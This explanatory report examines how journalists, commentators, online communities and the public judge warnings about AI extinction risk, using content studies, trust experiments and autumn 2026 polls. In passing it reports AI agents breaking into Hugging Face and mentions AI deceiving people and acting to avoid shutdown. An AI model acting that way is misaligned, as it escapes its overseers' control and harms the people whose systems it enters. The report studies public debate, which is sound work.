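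When Piper and Pearman also adjusted for the general tone of each article, the difference in caution fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The adjusted figure is weaker evidence than the comparison with other news, because a warning about AI makes an article negative, so adjusting for negativity removes some of the caution they were trying to measure. The other regions are not a neutral standard either, since a newspaper whose government is promoting AI may be reluctant to print bad news about it.

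The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Reporters can rely heavily on company sources, as Barakat found, and still write cautiously, since a company's own researchers may be issuing the warning. None of the studies counted how often that happened.

### How much coverage is about extinction

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published before ChatGPT's release. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent.

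The largest count for later years comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, which appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles mentioning it |
|---|---|
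| Societal (lost jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent content) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

García-Orosa and colleagues got a very different result in Spain. "Risks to civilisation and humanity" was the largest of their seven categories, with 27.7% of the 547 statements specifying who or what was at risk. Their category is wider, since it also includes autonomous weapons and espionage. Their search method may matter even more, because "existential risk" contains the word they searched for.

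Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about harm from AI, and seven are about extinction. If all seven use the word "risk" but only one in five of the others does, a search for the word finds about 26 stories, and 27% of those are about extinction. These numbers are invented, but they show how both results could be right.

The 7.2% figure has weaknesses. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos could collect only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. They also left out six further categories that the software could not identify reliably.

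Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The same three researchers found a similar difference when they looked more closely at the United States in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Their classification had no separate category for extinction, but in articles about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets tended to write about the annihilation of humanity and left-leaning outlets about chatbots with weak safeguards.

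Averages over two or three years also hide how much coverage varies from month to month. In the Spanish newspapers, warnings about threats to civilisation peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and again in November, during the Bletchley Park summit. In November they made up 42 of the 100 statements about AI risk.

### False balance and the lone voice

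Journalists learn to let both sides speak. This misleads people when nearly all the experts are on one side, because two quotations of equal length make a settled question look open. This is usually called false balance. In September 2025 President Trump warned pregnant women against paracetamol, and the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news reports that presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who describes real balance as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

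Quoting only one alarming voice can mislead people just as badly. A bulletin that reported only Hubinger's "above 10%" would not tell viewers that half of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or lower. A bulletin that quoted only LeCun could also mislead them.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether paired quotations mislead people even when they can see exactly how many experts are on each side. Nearly 800 Americans took part in three online experiments about films. Each participant assessed ten unnamed films, five that critics had liked and five that had divided them. For each film, participants saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, then estimated the film's overall score out of 100. One group also read a line from the most positive review and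 one from the most negative, and Koehler told them he had picked the lines that way.

People who read the paired quotations were worse at telling the good films from the mediocre ones. In the third experiment, they gave the good films 84 on average, while people who saw only the table gave them 89. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. The effects were modest, between about 0.3 and 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the largest came when Koehler made people read each quotation by having them rate it. He also discarded participants who barely distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones. This was odd, since the experiments measured that skill, but it probably made the effect look smaller.

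A fourth experiment, with 393 people, used the opinions of a panel of leading American economists. Asked whether a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. Compared with participants who saw only the percentages, those who also read one comment from each side thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On claims that did divide the panel, such as whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, the two comments made little difference.

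Koehler did not test scientific subjects, or subjects on which people already have strong opinions, and he says that either might change the result. Stating the expert consensus may help. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a later study in which readers gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading such a statement. Koehler's participants could see the exact figures, though, and the quotations still influenced them.

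For AI, the experiments are most relevant to well-established claims. It would be false balance for a reporter to give someone who denies that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face as much space as OpenAI's own account. Experts are divided on extinction, as they are on the minimum wage, so inviting Hinton and LeCun onto the same programme reflects a real disagreement, though it leaves out the many researchers whose estimates lie between theirs.

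### The coverage of September 2026

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that journalists failed to do their job after Coxon resigned. He complains in Prospect that the extensive coverage of Coxon and Hubinger contained "remarkably—I would say dismayingly—little interrogation of their provenance". He believes that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate for years, helped by a long line of stories about rebellious machines, and that politicians and journalists have few means of challenging a technologist's claims. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues more bluntly that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

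Source counts support Ball's complaint about deference, since reporters favoured people with ties to industry long before Coxon. His claim about reliability is weaker. An insider's salary is a reason for caution, but in Todd's review of recent AI forecasts, company leaders were more accurate than the general public or the superforecasters. Talking Points Memo makes the more precise objection that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. A reporter could have raised this objection with Hubinger by asking him a question about biology.

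Bode (2026) goes further than Ball in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accusing the press of presenting it as fact that AI had become as aware as a person and was about to wipe out the human race. Coxon had said neither, and some outlets were careful about the difference. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* said that an AI would not have to "wake up" to be dangerous, and listed the critics' objections, including that talk of extinction distracts from scams and lost jobs.

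Several outlets questioned the warnings or the companies behind them. The Los Angeles Times ran a column that relied on Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls such forecasts prophecies, but not until 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. The columnist thought hardly any news site or cable show had resisted the story. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* looked at the companies' interests, noting that Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had recently joined a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government pressed other countries to regulate AI lightly.

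A handful of articles can't show how common such questions were. Ball and Bode give their impressions, and the content analyses include no articles published after October 2024. Linehan (2026) complains in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". More reporters could have explained what each speaker was in a position to know, even though none could have told readers whether AI will kill everyone.

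People who side with Coxon could make the opposite complaint, that journalists were quicker to ask what the warners had to gain than what their critics had to gain. The record is mixed. CBS asked Huang about Nvidia's commercial interest when he dismissed the danger. But other critics' interests are often harder to see than a chip maker's, and "sceptic" sounds like it describes a temperament, so readers may not think to ask who pays them.

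## How commentators and online communities judge credibility

Columnists, bloggers and people posting online can judge a warning without interviewing anyone, and many begin by asking what sort of person issued it. They consider the speaker's friends, age and manner, or notice that the warning sounds like a sermon or a film plot. These details can be evidence about the speaker, but they are much weaker evidence about AI.

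### Strange people and their friends

Many people who work on AI safety come from the rationalist movement, which Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, or from effective altruism, which applies similar methods to charity. Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles, according to Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, which draws on a newspaper profile.

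Newport argued in a *New York Times* column that apocalyptic talk from leading AI figures doesn't mean they have seen evidence others haven't, because rationalists always talk about AI that way. He cited the Chinese government and Jensen Huang as calmer sources. He had already argued in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that rationalists spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, and that the release of ChatGPT led them to ask what would happen *when* it did.

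In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal uses the term "Weirdo Argument" for dismissing claims about AI risk because the people making them are odd. He donates to effective altruist causes and knows people in these circles, which he says may bias him. He grants that the circles are odd, mentioning polyamory and sex parties, but rejects the argument. He is baffled that anyone would defer to the Chinese Communist Party on the question, and says nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose alarm.

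Newport's argument is better than a joke about odd people, because a listener learns nothing from a prediction of upheaval by a group that would have made it whatever the evidence, however many members repeat it. But the rationalists expected rapid progress before most people did and were right, so their expectation was more than a shared habit. Hinton also came to a similar worry by a different route. Talking Points Memo's writer, who finds much of the rationalists' thinking absurd, says their prominence among the doomers gives him "a lot of pause" but doesn't show that AI is fine.

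Duncan (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the rationalist community fostered abusive experiments, race science and an affection for autocracy, and that this matters now that its former members want the public's trust. If Duncan is right, this history is a reason not to let such a community supervise itself, but it has no bearing on whether Bostrom's argument is sound.

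Others dismiss the kind of people who give the warnings. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* describes rationalists, futurists and effective altruists as "the most exhausting humans who ever lived", then makes the better point that most of the insiders who predict doom have kept their jobs. In *AI #189*, Zvi complained in October 2026 that personal attacks, above all on effective altruists, had become the main strategy against the warnings. He thought the aim was to make people reject the warnings because of who gave them.

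In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a conservative editor agreed with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein about AI. The editor had long criticized Klein and usually took his support for an idea as a bad sign. But in the editor's view, the Hugging Face break-in had turned unreliable AI agents from "sci-fi-sounding speculation" into "established fact". The evidence for the break-in did not depend on Klein, so the editor could accept it without trusting him.

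### Youth and seniority

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggested that Coxon, who is 27, and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers", though Hubinger leads a research field at Anthropic. Samuel Marks used rank to support concern about AI risk, saying that more senior staff at AI companies are more concerned.

Rank could matter, because senior people see more of a company's plans and have watched more forecasts fail, but they may also be further from the work. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed AI professionals and found that senior ones struggled to keep their expertise current. One manager, whom they call Diana, said that a skill set "becomes antiquated overnight" and that the new kind of system scared her. Younger interviewees found the pace of change more exciting. If the same is true at Anthropic, some of the extra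 concern that Marks noticed may come from losing touch with the technology.

Senior staff may also be more worried because worried employees are more likely to stay long enough to become senior. Suppose a company whose founders fear AI hires 100 people, half of them worried. If 30 of the worried and 15 of the others stay, two-thirds of the senior staff will be worried, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which covered many employers, seniority made little difference.

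### Doomers, deniers and shills

The label "doomer" indicates roughly what someone has concluded, but it is of limited use as a shortcut because people who share it have different reasons. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for instance, disagree about how likely disaster is and why. When members of the forum LessWrong discussed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one objected that its talk of a single doomer movement made it easy to stay on a "high horse". The label has also become political. The American Conservative describes a "developing right-wing consensus" that doomerism is "dumb if not dastardly".

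People who warn about AI risk also use loaded words. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, titled a 2021 paper that Field cites *AI Risk Denialism*. The word "denialism" likens sceptics to people who deny climate change, though AI researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction.

"Shill" accuses someone of praising or attacking a thing for undisclosed pay. Unlike "doomer", it is a checkable claim, so the accuser ought to name the payer. Townhall named no donors in its insinuation about Coxon's scholarships.

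Even people who prefer to argue from evidence judge one another's conduct. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" before answering his arguments.

### Prophets and science fiction

Newport guessed in his blog post about Coxon that AI leaders see themselves as prophets summoning a "digital deity" that will "either heal the world or destroy it". The comparison applies to both boosters and doomers. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* begins by asking whether readers have "heard the prophecy", and says that AI companies would not be the first "cult leaders to profit from predictions of apocalypse".

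Both The Contrarian and Defector bring up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who foresaw it and did not help build it. The basilisk makes the people who discuss it sound foolish, but neither Hubinger's estimate nor Bostrom's argument relies on it.

A resemblance to religion or fiction might be a sign that people are drawn to an idea for reasons other than the evidence. Prospect traces the story of rebellious machines from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. In the newspaper articles about AI that Anthis and colleagues analysed, "science fiction" was among the terms closest in use to "dystopian future". Readers therefore already know a similar story when they come across a new warning, which may make the warning sound plausible or silly.

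Commentators cannot tell from a story's plot whether to take its scenario seriously. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, but he also wrote about a time machine and an invasion from Mars. Only people who knew physics and astronomy could judge which of these to take seriously.

In the comments under Newport's post about superintelligence as a fairy tale, one reader called the industry's leaders "sci-fi fanboys suffering from arrested development". Another answered that swarms of fast AI agents could do immense harm without superintelligence by exploiting small flaws in banking and communications systems before people could fix them. The second reader's claim would be worth checking even if the first reader were right about the industry's leaders.

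### What opponents actually disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that the two sides' disagreement about extinction mostly doesn't come from their characters or values. This makes personal judgements less useful. The study covered 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which include long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke the guests' remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated.

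Yann LeCun argued that everyone will have an AI assistant that is at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them and that works like a spam filter. Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

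The team paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others:

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises on both sides | Share of root disagreements |
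|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts produced more than twice as many disagreements as expected from their share of the discussion, while claims about present facts produced about half as many as expected. The debate about jobs followed a similar pattern. Arguments about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of them to be sure.

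The approach is limited because Fridman chooses his guests, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them. Speakers also leave values unstated more often than other premises, so the finding depends on how well the software guessed them. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that moral conflict was not the main cause of disagreement.

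Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more supporting premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. An admirer might call that thorough, but Pinker would see more assumptions that could fail. A commentator choosing between LeCun and Yampolskiy would learn more by asking whether people could undo an AI disaster than by judging either man's character.

### How people talk about AI

Anthis and colleagues studied a much wider range of talk about AI, collecting 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. Software grouped words that people use in similar ways, producing topics such as "bias", "job replacement" and "existential risk". The team used these topics to guide 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023.

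The interviewees had trouble keeping up, explaining their work to other people, deciding who was responsible for harm, and weighing one goal against another. Meera, for example, told her family that she sold data. Marco, who worked in AI policy, said he left the choice between competing goals to others. The team found three recurring debates: whether an AI's abilities are designed or emerge from training on a huge scale, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

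The positions people take in the first two debates affect which warnings sound credible. Newport describes an AI agent as "an old-fashioned computer program" that asks a language model what to do next and blindly does it, which makes the danger sound like something engineers could decide not to build. Coxon writes of "superhuman systems" that will acquire power, which makes the danger sound harder to stop. Both descriptions are partly accurate, and each makes its author's conclusion seem more natural.

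The team found the interviewees through LinkedIn, all of them spoke English, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The study is better evidence of the kinds of difficulty professionals describe than of how common each one is.

People's style also depends on the platform. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how five sources describe health uses of language models. YouTube had the most positive tone, TikTok scored highest for "clout" (language that sounds confident and high in status), and Reddit scored highest for "authenticity". These scores measure word choice, so a TikTok video can score high for clout even if its claims are false.

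Popularity is no better a guide to credibility. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that YouTube videos about controversial and ethical questions drew many comments, while highly technical and future-oriented videos were associated with fewer subscribers. Someone who trusts the channels with the most subscribers will probably miss some of the people who explain the technology in the most detail.

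### Rules for judging sources

Some communities judge sources by rules instead of impressions. Wikipedia's editors prefer publishers with a reputation for checking facts, and debate doubtful ones on a public noticeboard. They list the results, with ratings that range from "generally reliable" to sources that editors should almost never cite, such as the *Daily Mail*. The strength of the arguments is supposed to decide the outcome, not the number of votes. Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources.

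Under these rules, Wikipedia editors may cite people's own posts for facts about themselves, but not for claims about others. They could cite Coxon's thread for his reasons for leaving Anthropic. They could not cite it for his colleagues' fear that AI might kill everyone, though he was unusually well placed to report this, and would have to wait for a reliable publication to cover the claim. The rule keeps out many unreliable claims, but it makes Wikipedia depend on journalists to choose which insiders' accounts to report.

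On LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. Members often state probabilities and refer to one another's past predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, scores its users' forecasts once the answers are known. An unknown person can earn trust through these votes and forecasts without a degree or a famous employer. But LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members whom others have voted up, which gives established opinions an advantage. Nobody can score the forecast that many members care about most, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

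X displays follower counts, which measure attention. Its blue tick once meant that the company had confirmed who someone was, but since late 2022 people have been able to buy one. X's best tool for judging claims is Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The published method predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

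In a simplified case, "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. If one side all rate a note 1 and the other side all rate it 0, the note's slant accounts for the whole pattern and its helpfulness score is 0. If both sides rate it 1, its score is 0.5. X's original threshold for showing a note was about 0.4, so only the second note would appear. This method works for a fake quotation or a wrong date, which both sides can recognise, but it can't do much about a prediction like Coxon's, because both sides would have to agree on the future.

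### Whether ordinary people can rate news outlets

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) tested lay judgement in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. They asked 1,010 Americans in one experiment and 970 in another how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites were mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published plainly false stories.

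Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups rated them well above the other two types. With each party weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Excluding ratings from people who had never heard of an outlet made the public much worse at telling good outlets from bad. People tended to distrust unfamiliar sites, and most of the bad sites were unfamiliar.

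A reader who distrusts every unfamiliar source will therefore avoid most fake news but also reject good specialist newsletters. The result also concerns outlets that differ greatly in quality. Hinton and LeCun both appear in reputable newspapers, so knowing which newspapers are reputable doesn't help a reader decide which of them to believe.

### Paid creators

Campaigners and companies both recruit people with online audiences, and benefit from the trust that audiences place in those people. The Future of Life Institute promotes its cause through its Digital Media Accelerator, which funds creators who make material about AI and its risks. In 2024 OpenAI promoted Sora, its video generator, by giving a few hundred artists free early access. That November some of the artists opened the tool to the public, complaining that OpenAI was using them for publicity and required its approval for whatever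 they shared. OpenAI suspended access within hours.

Viewers need to know when a creator is paid, because ten creators with the same funder are less independent than they look. American consumer rules call for people to disclose payment for promoting a product but are much less clear about payment for promoting a cause, so a viewer may have to search the funder's website to learn whether a creator was paid.

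## Whom the public trusts on AI risk

Few viewers check a funder's website before deciding whether to believe a video. They judge the speaker on what they can see, and psychologists are fairly confident that they look for signs that the speaker knows the subject, tells the truth and means well. A speaker can do well on one of these and badly on another, which helps to explain why most Americans in the autumn of 2026 distrusted the heads of AI companies but shared their fears.

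### Competence, honesty and goodwill

*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced a questionnaire about how trustworthy an expert seems, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. People rate a speaker on 14 pairs of opposite words, using a seven-point scale. Six pairs, such as competent and incompetent, measure expertise. Four pairs, such as honest and dishonest, measure integrity, and another four, such as considerate and inconsiderate, measure benevolence. When 237 people and then 345 students rated a fictional science blogger, their answers fell into these three groups both times.

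The team then tested whether people use the scales separately. It showed 137 people a short blog entry about neurology and descriptions of six men who might have written it. These are the average ratings, where 7 is the best possible and 4 is the midpoint:

| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student after three semesters | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
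| Internationally recognised professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Neurologist whose colleagues say he hid awkward findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Neurologist who publishes all his data for others to check | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Neurologist accused of rushing out a drug for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Neurologist who wants his work to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The man accused of chasing profit scored four points lower on goodwill than the man who wanted to help patients, but only about one point lower on expertise. Readers still thought he knew more than the student. They also rated him as no more honest than the man who had hidden his findings, although he was accused of greed.

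The participants' average age was 26, and three-quarters were women. They saw all six men in a row, which probably sharpened the contrasts, and they rated the authors without saying whether they believed the blog entry. Still, the chief executive of an AI company resembles the man with the drug, in that a listener can think he understands the product very well and would sell it whatever it did to people.

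Speakers can improve their ratings by admitting faults. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, participants used the same word pairs to rate a fictional researcher, Dr. Romberg. The paper reports that researchers who criticise their own work and promise to do better seem more trustworthy to the public, and their future findings more credible. Hubinger's admission about Anthropic's missing alignment plan was similar, though much more depends on that plan than on Dr. Romberg's study of group sizes.

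### Recognising experts by their conclusions

The Münster experiment attributed the same text to different authors. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman instead kept the scientist the same and changed his conclusion. Their 2011 study questioned 1,500 American adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. They first measured people's values on two scales, one running from respect for rank and tradition to a belief in equality, and the other from leaving individuals alone to looking after the community.

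Participants then imagined that a friend was going to read a scientist's book to make up her mind about climate change. The fictional scientist had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another, and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled. Kahan's team asked everyone whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

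When the scientist warned of danger, 88% of people who valued equality and community accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of people who valued rank and individual freedom. When he called the evidence unsettled, the second group was more likely to accept him. The team found the same tendency with nuclear waste and with laws on carrying concealed handguns.

This can make both camps think that science supports their view, in which case advice to "trust the experts" is little use. In the same study, 78% of the people who valued equality and community said that most expert scientists agree the earth is warming, compared with 19% of those who valued rank and freedom.

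In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that experiments like this one cannot show that people's values distort their judgement, because someone who sincerely wants the truth will also doubt a scientist who contradicts their existing opinion.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is a serious danger. She believes that real experts are right 80% of the time and that everyone else is right half the time, and she gives a scientist a 70% chance of being a real expert. Out of 1,000 such scientists, she would expect 182 of the 700 real experts to call climate change a serious danger (56 correctly and 126 by mistake), along with 150 of the other 300. If her scientist calls it a serious danger, she should lower her estimate that he is a real expert from 70% to 182 in 332, or 55%. If he says it isn't one, she should raise her estimate to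 78%. She applies the same rule in both cases and has no wish to reach either answer.

Kahan objects that people who judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion can't learn from it. The example suggests how to distinguish them from the woman. Although she lowers her rating of the scientist's expertise, she should still raise her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 21%, because he may well be a real expert. A person who lowers that rating and stays at 10% is reasoning badly. The 2011 experiment measured only whether people lowered their rating of his expertise, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

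Researchers also dispute whether it helps to tell people how far experts agree. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists think people are causing global warming. Participants' own estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, and conservatives' estimates rose too. Kahan replied that the message did little to change opinions about what to do about warming. The dispute matters less for warnings of extinction from AI, because experts are divided on them.

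### Nanotechnology and geoengineering

Kahan has also studied opinions on unfamiliar technologies. In 2009 he and his colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms, with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it. Among those who received no information, values made little difference to whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who first read a paragraph on the benefits and a paragraph on the risks, opinions split along much the same lines as opinions on climate change.

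In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues studied whether the proposed remedy for a problem affects how people judge the evidence. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the earth. The researchers gave 3,000 people in the United States and England the same scientific information about climate change. Those who had first read about geoengineering were less divided than the others over whether the science was valid. One explanation is that people who dislike limits on industry had less reason to reject the evidence once they had read about another remedy.

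Warnings about AI also usually come with a remedy, most often regulation or a slowdown. If Kahan is right, people who dislike regulation will be slower to accept Hinton or Hubinger as experts, and people who dislike big companies will be slower to accept Huang. The polls below show that party politics has so far affected opinions about the danger less than opinions about the remedy, but the nanotechnology experiment is a reason to doubt that this will last.

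### Whom Americans say they trust

When pollsters offer a list of sources, Americans tend to favour scientists who don't work for AI companies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The leading choices included university AI researchers, international bodies, nonprofit AI researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

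People who had never used AI were the most likely to trust nobody (35%), but trusting nobody was also common among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%). So many of the most worried people did not get their worry from a source they trust, or at least not from one they were willing to name.

The survey also scored people on how much they knew about what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. They were also the least likely to see extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI (48%, against 79% of those with the highest scores). Part of this link between knowledge and worry comes from the scale itself. Two of the abilities it tested were deceiving people and acting to avoid shutdown, so anyone who thinks reports of these are hype loses points for saying so.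 Respondents were also told that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", ahead of the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). For the chief executives of AI companies, it reports only that 13% trusted them "a lot" and 34% "not at all". These figures can't be fairly compared with the others, because the share who trusted executives "a lot" or "some" could be anywhere from 13% to 66%.

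The same poll found that among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 44% would trust an AI chief executive more than their member of Congress on regulating AI, while 34% would trust their member of Congress more. The public as a whole favoured their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the gala at which the network presented the findings, but that is not much of a reason to doubt them, since they are unflattering to AI executives.

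Other polls suggest that people mainly doubt the companies' goodwill. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine.

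In 2025 researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania reported that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because people doubted AI scientists' prudence, fearing that their work would have unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party than opinions of climate scientists.

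In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to see AI as very or extremely risky for society, at 47% and 49% (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). They did differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

The Wisconsin team also measured how much people accept science as an authority. Among those who accept it least, 53% saw AI as very or extremely risky, compared with 48% of those who accept it most. The two groups differed far more about the benefits, which 18% of the first group and 37% of the second rated highly. Those who least accept science were at least as worried as everyone else, though scientists' warnings probably did little to persuade them.

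Most Americans also don't think that people are exaggerating AI's importance. The Pew Research Center asked whether AI was being made a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in September 2025 that 21% said bigger, 36% said smaller and 36% said about right. The question covered AI in general, so people who answered "smaller" may have been thinking of jobs or schools.

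### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed the public again within days of Coxon's resignation. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll of 2,051 adults, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people. Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 people, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, and published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

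| Poll | Date in September | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| CBS News | 16–18 | most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and more worry that people will misuse it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | ended 20 | 73% worry that AI companies are doing too little to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival; 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders |

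Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, goes further than the Politico poll's results. In the poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The poll did not define "moderate", and someone who sees a moderate risk may not be terrified. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

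In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. These results are roughly what one would expect from the geoengineering experiment, although Trump had also taken a side by then, and some of his supporters may have followed him.

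### Why people share the fears of leaders they distrust

The leaders of AI companies have issued some of the best-known warnings about AI risk, but 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have given both answers.

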